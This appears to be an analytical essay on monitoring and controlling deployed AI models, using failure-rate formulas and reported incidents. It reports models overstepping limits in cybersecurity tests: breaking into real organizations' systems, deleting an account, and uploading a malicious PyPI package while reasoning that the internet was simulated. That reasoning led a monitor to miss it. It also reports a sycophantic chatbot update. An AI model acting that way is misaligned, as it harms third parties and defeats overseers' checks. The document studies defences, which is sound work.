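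Usually more do, because the monitor finds only a share $q$ of failures and the response takes time. If there are $\lambda$ failures a day and staff need $d$ days after the alarm to stop them, the expected total is

$$F = \frac{k}{q} + \lambda d$$

Suppose a model fails 100 times a day, the monitor detects 1% of failures, the developer waits for five detections before responding, and the response takes two days. Then 500 failures happen before the alarm and another 200 after it. If the monitor instead detected half of all failures, and staff acted on the first confirmed case and stopped the model within 30 minutes, about four failures would still happen.

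Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does. Mistakenly issuing 700 refunds of $20 costs $14,000, but even four failures are too many if each gives a capable person a working plan for a weapon.

### Signs before the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. There was a sign before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, about six weeks earlier.

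The warning signs were less clear at Anthropic, where Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems in four incidents, also during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic reports that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same two problems, which were recklessness in pursuit of a task and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

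A mild problem is a useful warning only if it becomes more common as severe behavior becomes more likely. Anthropic's figures for biased reasoning don't show this pattern.

| Model | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning, late in training | Simulated test runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 31% |
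| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 33% |

Mythos 5 behaved by far the worst in the simulated tests but had the lowest rate of the mild problem in training. The training rates are only roughly comparable because the models trained on different mixtures of tasks, and the tests were designed to provoke bad behavior. Still, nobody could have identified Mythos 5 as the worst model from the training rates alone.

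The best reply is that a developer can rely on many imperfect signs instead of one perfect one. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes testing a model in many ways and going back to an earlier step of development whenever substantial warning signs appear. The essay's hypothesis, which it presents as uncertain, is that this process will fairly soon produce a model with no warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned.

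The proposal's weakness is that a fix may remove the signs of a problem without removing the problem itself. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of removing the problem, a 10% chance of removing only the signs (a cosmetic fix), and a 40% chance of leaving the signs in place. A developer who keeps trying until the signs disappear ends up with a sound model about 83% of the time (50/60). If real and cosmetic fixes are equally likely, the figure is 50%, however many attempts it takes. The proposal therefore depends on how often a fix is cosmetic, which is very hard to measure because a cosmetic fix looks like a real one.

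### What monitors recognized and missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company didn't catch this before release. Its release checks didn't test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small trial in which users seemed to like the new version.

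The trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which the update had also added to the model's training. OpenAI thinks training on these ratings probably made the model more agreeable. A monitor that scores a model on a measure the model was trained to increase will tend to show success precisely when that measure is misleading.

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on transcripts of three of its four incidents. One monitor reviews transcripts after the fact. Another, called auto mode, checks each action a coding agent proposes and can block it.

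| Monitor | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review after the fact | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Flags about 1% of actions, so would probably have missed the incident | Catches the incident |
| Auto mode | Blocks 55% of actions | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 7% of actions |

The review would have missed the incident that worries Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Its written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation, so the monitor treated the upload as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of them. But the monitor caught the research model only because that model wrote that it had done harm, and without the reasoning the monitor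 flagged nothing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents.

None of these monitors was running on the tests in which the incidents occurred. OpenAI's current monitor of models' reasoning was not running either, though it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. Wider coverage is a good remedy for both failures, and for the unlogged traffic described in the previous section. Running the monitors after the fact probably makes them look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers already knew what kind of behavior to look for.

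### How long discovery took

The developers took anywhere from days to months to discover these incidents.

| Incident | Harm began | Developer recognized it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | 3 days |
| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems | July 11, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | 9 days |
| Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July | April 2026 | July 24, 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks |
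| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months |

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI noticed within days because the behavior was common in ordinary conversations. A failure that occurred once in ten million uses would not have stood out in two days of user feedback.

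Anthropic detected its incidents late mostly because it had not been looking for them. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 test runs. Two of the three affected organizations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

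The review also missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the January incident among them in August, while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) confirms that nobody had found it earlier.

The delays could have been much shorter, because each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work and a monitor that read the transcripts as they grew would have had hours to respond. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took 2,074 actions. It found the real company at about action 1,816 and deleted a user's account about 95 actions later. Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

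Agents that work for hours give a monitor this chance, but a chatbot that answers a dangerous question in ten seconds doesn't.

### After the alarm

An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and that staff traced it to the agents. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, and the break-in came two weeks later. Another team had observed some of the agents' unauthorized messages in May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the messages were.

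Anthropic had a similar problem with monitors that flagged flawed training tasks. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use for longer. This mistake is understandable when most flags are false.

In response, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That seems sensible for an internal test, where a needless pause wastes some computing time. The rule is harder to apply to a product that hundreds of millions of people use, especially if some of them rely on it for medical or emergency work. A company will keep to such a rule only if false alarms are rare enough that it can tolerate the pauses.

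Sometimes the developer learns of a failure too late to prevent the harm. The package that Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI was available for less than an hour, and 15 systems installed it before PyPI's security system took it down. Anthropic didn't learn of the package until long afterwards.

### Low-stakes and irreversible errors

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes settings, which place very different demands on a monitor. His *Low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that only average behavior over a long period counts. That period must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When inputs change, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it and the total harm stays small, so a developer doesn't have to predict the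 deployment distribution.

Christiano makes the goal precise. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can change the expected outcome, $\ell$ the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The system should do worse than an aligned one by no more than a constant times

$$\rho\,\ell\,\sqrt{T}$$

The average loss per decision is then proportional to $\rho\ell/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as the system keeps running. If $\ell$ is 100, and ignoring the constant factor, the average loss falls from about $0.1\rho$ after a million decisions to $0.01\rho$ after 100 million. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for simple (convex) learning problems, but Christiano offers only an informal argument for neural networks.

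The product $\rho\ell$ is the damage that AI systems can do before retraining, and the bound is of little use unless that damage is small compared with everything at stake. A service that is used a billion times a day and takes five days to correct an error makes five billion decisions in the meantime. Such a service is low-stakes only if a typical error does very little harm and the errors can't add up to something irreversible.

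Christiano imagines a low-stakes world in which every large change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. If people can't understand the individual steps, things can still go badly wrong "in a thousand tiny pieces". A monitor that counts failures would not help, because nobody would label any single step as a failure.

An earlier post by Christiano, *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), deals with the opposite setting, in which a catastrophe is an event so bad that it must never happen. During training, the developer can ask a judge whether any imagined course of events would be catastrophic. In deployment there is no time to ask, and a single catastrophe means the system has failed, so monitoring can only record the failure afterward.

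The developer therefore has to find the dangerous situations beforehand. In principle, one could search every possible environment before each real episode, train the system on any catastrophe found, and repeat until none remained. That search is far too large, so Christiano suggests training an adversary to look for such situations, but warns that this probably can't work on its own. The method also assumes that some way of acting is never catastrophic in any situation. When the system is powerful, a person might judge an action harmless when it is catastrophic, so Christiano proposes that a team of people and AI, more competent than the system in training, do the judging.

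Most AI products belong to both settings. The same model may draft emails and have permission to delete a company's database, so a developer has to sort actions, rather than whole products, by whether their effects can be undone.

### Five cases

**Many small failures before a large one.** Monitoring works best here. Suppose warnings occur $w$ times a day, catastrophes occur $c$ times a day, and the monitor finds a share $q$ of the warnings. The next event that anyone notices is a warning with probability $wq/(wq+c)$. If the developer waits for $k$ warnings, the chance that they all come before the first catastrophe is

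$$\left(\frac{wq}{wq+c}\right)^{k}$$

If there are on average 100 small failures that could serve as warnings for every catastrophe, and a monitor finds a tenth of them, a developer who acts on the first detected warning has a 91% chance of getting it before the catastrophe. A developer who waits for five warnings has a 62% chance of getting them in time, or 95% if the monitor finds every warning. These figures assume constant rates and independent events, and they ignore the time needed to respond. The developer also has to recognize that the small failures and the catastrophe have the same cause.

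When harm follows an output after a delay, the developer has time to act, provided that the monitor can detect the dangerous output. If the model gives 100 dangerous answers a day and each leads to harm 30 days later, an alarm on day five comes after 500 answers but before any harm. Switching off the model doesn't recall those answers, so someone has to find the people who received them and stop them from acting on them. If the answers look harmless and only the harm reveals the problem, the delay makes matters worse, because the model will have given 3,000 such answers before the first harm occurs.

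If the first failure is itself catastrophic, one catastrophe happens even with $k=1$ and a perfect monitor. If the probability of a catastrophe is one in a trillion per use, a service with a billion daily uses has a 31% chance of at least one within a year. A clean record provides little reassurance. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe over the next year is at most 1% requires 300 years without one at the same traffic volume. Near misses may give some warning, but not of a dangerous type of input that has not yet appeared.

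All copies of a model share the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. In four separate runs of one Anthropic test, Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its fictional target. At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of one in ten million means 36,500 failures a year, or 100 a day if they arrive steadily. But the same 36,500 failures could occur in about five minutes if a new prompt made up 1% of traffic and the model failed on it every time. A 30-minute response would then come after more than 200,000 failures.

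A burst is at least quick to detect. Even a monitor that finds only 1% of failures would find its first after about a second, and a single fix would correct every copy. Almost all of the delay would then come from the people or systems that have to respond. A monitor built from the same model might miss the burst entirely if it shared the weakness.

The Alignment Research Center points out that an AI system is typically used more in deployment than in training. Suppose a model can't tell the two apart and has a one-in-a-billion chance of taking a catastrophic action per use. The action would have a 1% chance of occurring during ten million uses in training and testing, but a 63% chance of occurring on the first day of deployment if the model is used a billion times that day. If the model acts only when a particular opportunity arises, even a correct estimate of its failure rate before then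 may be zero.

A developer can respond by creating the opportunity, or by re-running a model from a moment when one occurred. Anthropic did the latter with the research model, which had stopped its attack after recognizing that its target was real. In July the company counted this as an encouraging sign, but when it re-ran the model from the same point, the model stopped only about 5% of the time. The good outcome in the original transcript had been mostly luck, which rereading that transcript would not have shown. The developer must think of the opportunity or have seen it, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes the test.

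### Staged release, blocking and approval

In a staged release, the developer gives a new model to a small share of users first. This affects the number of failures less than one might expect. In the earlier example, the developer waits for five confirmed failures, the monitor finds 1% of failures, and the response takes two days.

| Release | Share of failures found | Days until the alarm | Failures before the alarm | Failures during the response |
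|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1% | 5 | 500 | 200 |
| 1% of traffic | 1% | 500 | 500 | 2 |
| 1% of traffic | 50% | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Releasing a model to a hundredth as many users reduces failures during the response to an alarm, but it takes the same number of failures to trigger the alarm, and they take 100 times as long to accumulate. The large gain comes from examining each conversation far more closely, which the smaller volume makes possible.

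Besides a rate estimate, staged release needs early users who resemble later ones, stages long enough for delayed harm to appear, and a measure that detects the failure. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update lacked such a measure. An early stage also provides very little evidence about catastrophic first failures. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion, a week without a failure at 1% of traffic implies only a 1% chance that the next week, at full traffic, will also pass without one.

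Blocking individual outputs can prevent even the first failure. In the example with 100 failures a day, a filter that catches 99% of them misses one a day. The filter has to detect each dangerous output before anyone receives it, so the developer needs to know its catch rate on severe failures, including new kinds. It also has to let most harmless outputs through, since each false flag blocks a legitimate use. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three incidents that the company studied in depth. But they would also have blocked the legitimate exercise, whose instructions openly describe an attack. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers in such tests because of their high flag rate.

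A filter's effectiveness also depends on what happens after a block. When Anthropic simulated auto mode's blocks, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar again. Suppose a harmful task takes ten steps and a filter has an independent 7% chance of catching each one, the share it blocked for the research model. If the first block ends the task, the filter stops the task about half the time. With a 66% catch rate, it nearly always does. Real steps are not independent, and a filter may miss all of them for the same reason. Ending the task also doesn't help if the first step causes the harm.

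The Alignment Research Center notes that filtering a model's outputs in a high-stakes situation could itself be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative. A chatbot can always refuse to answer, but a system that controls a power grid during a storm may have no equivalent option. *Online Learning 3: Adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, a mathematical model of when a learner should check for catastrophes, assumes that at least one option carries no risk of catastrophe.

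The third safeguard is to require approval before any irreversible action. This drops Christiano's assumption that there is no time to consult a judge, which many tasks don't need. Nobody would have suffered if Mythos 5 had waited a day for permission to publish its package. The number of requests can be manageable too. If a company's agents take ten million actions a day and one in 10,000 is irreversible, people have to review 1,000 requests a day. At five minutes each, that is full-time work for about ten people.

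Human approval of irreversible actions works only if the system identifies those actions before taking them and the reviewers understand what they are approving. If an automatic check misses 1% of irreversible actions and reviewers wrongly approve 10% of the dangerous ones they see, about 11% of dangerous actions still go ahead. Planted test cases can measure both error rates, but only for dangers someone has thought of. A harmful sequence of small steps may never trigger an approval request if each step is reversible and looks harmless on its own.
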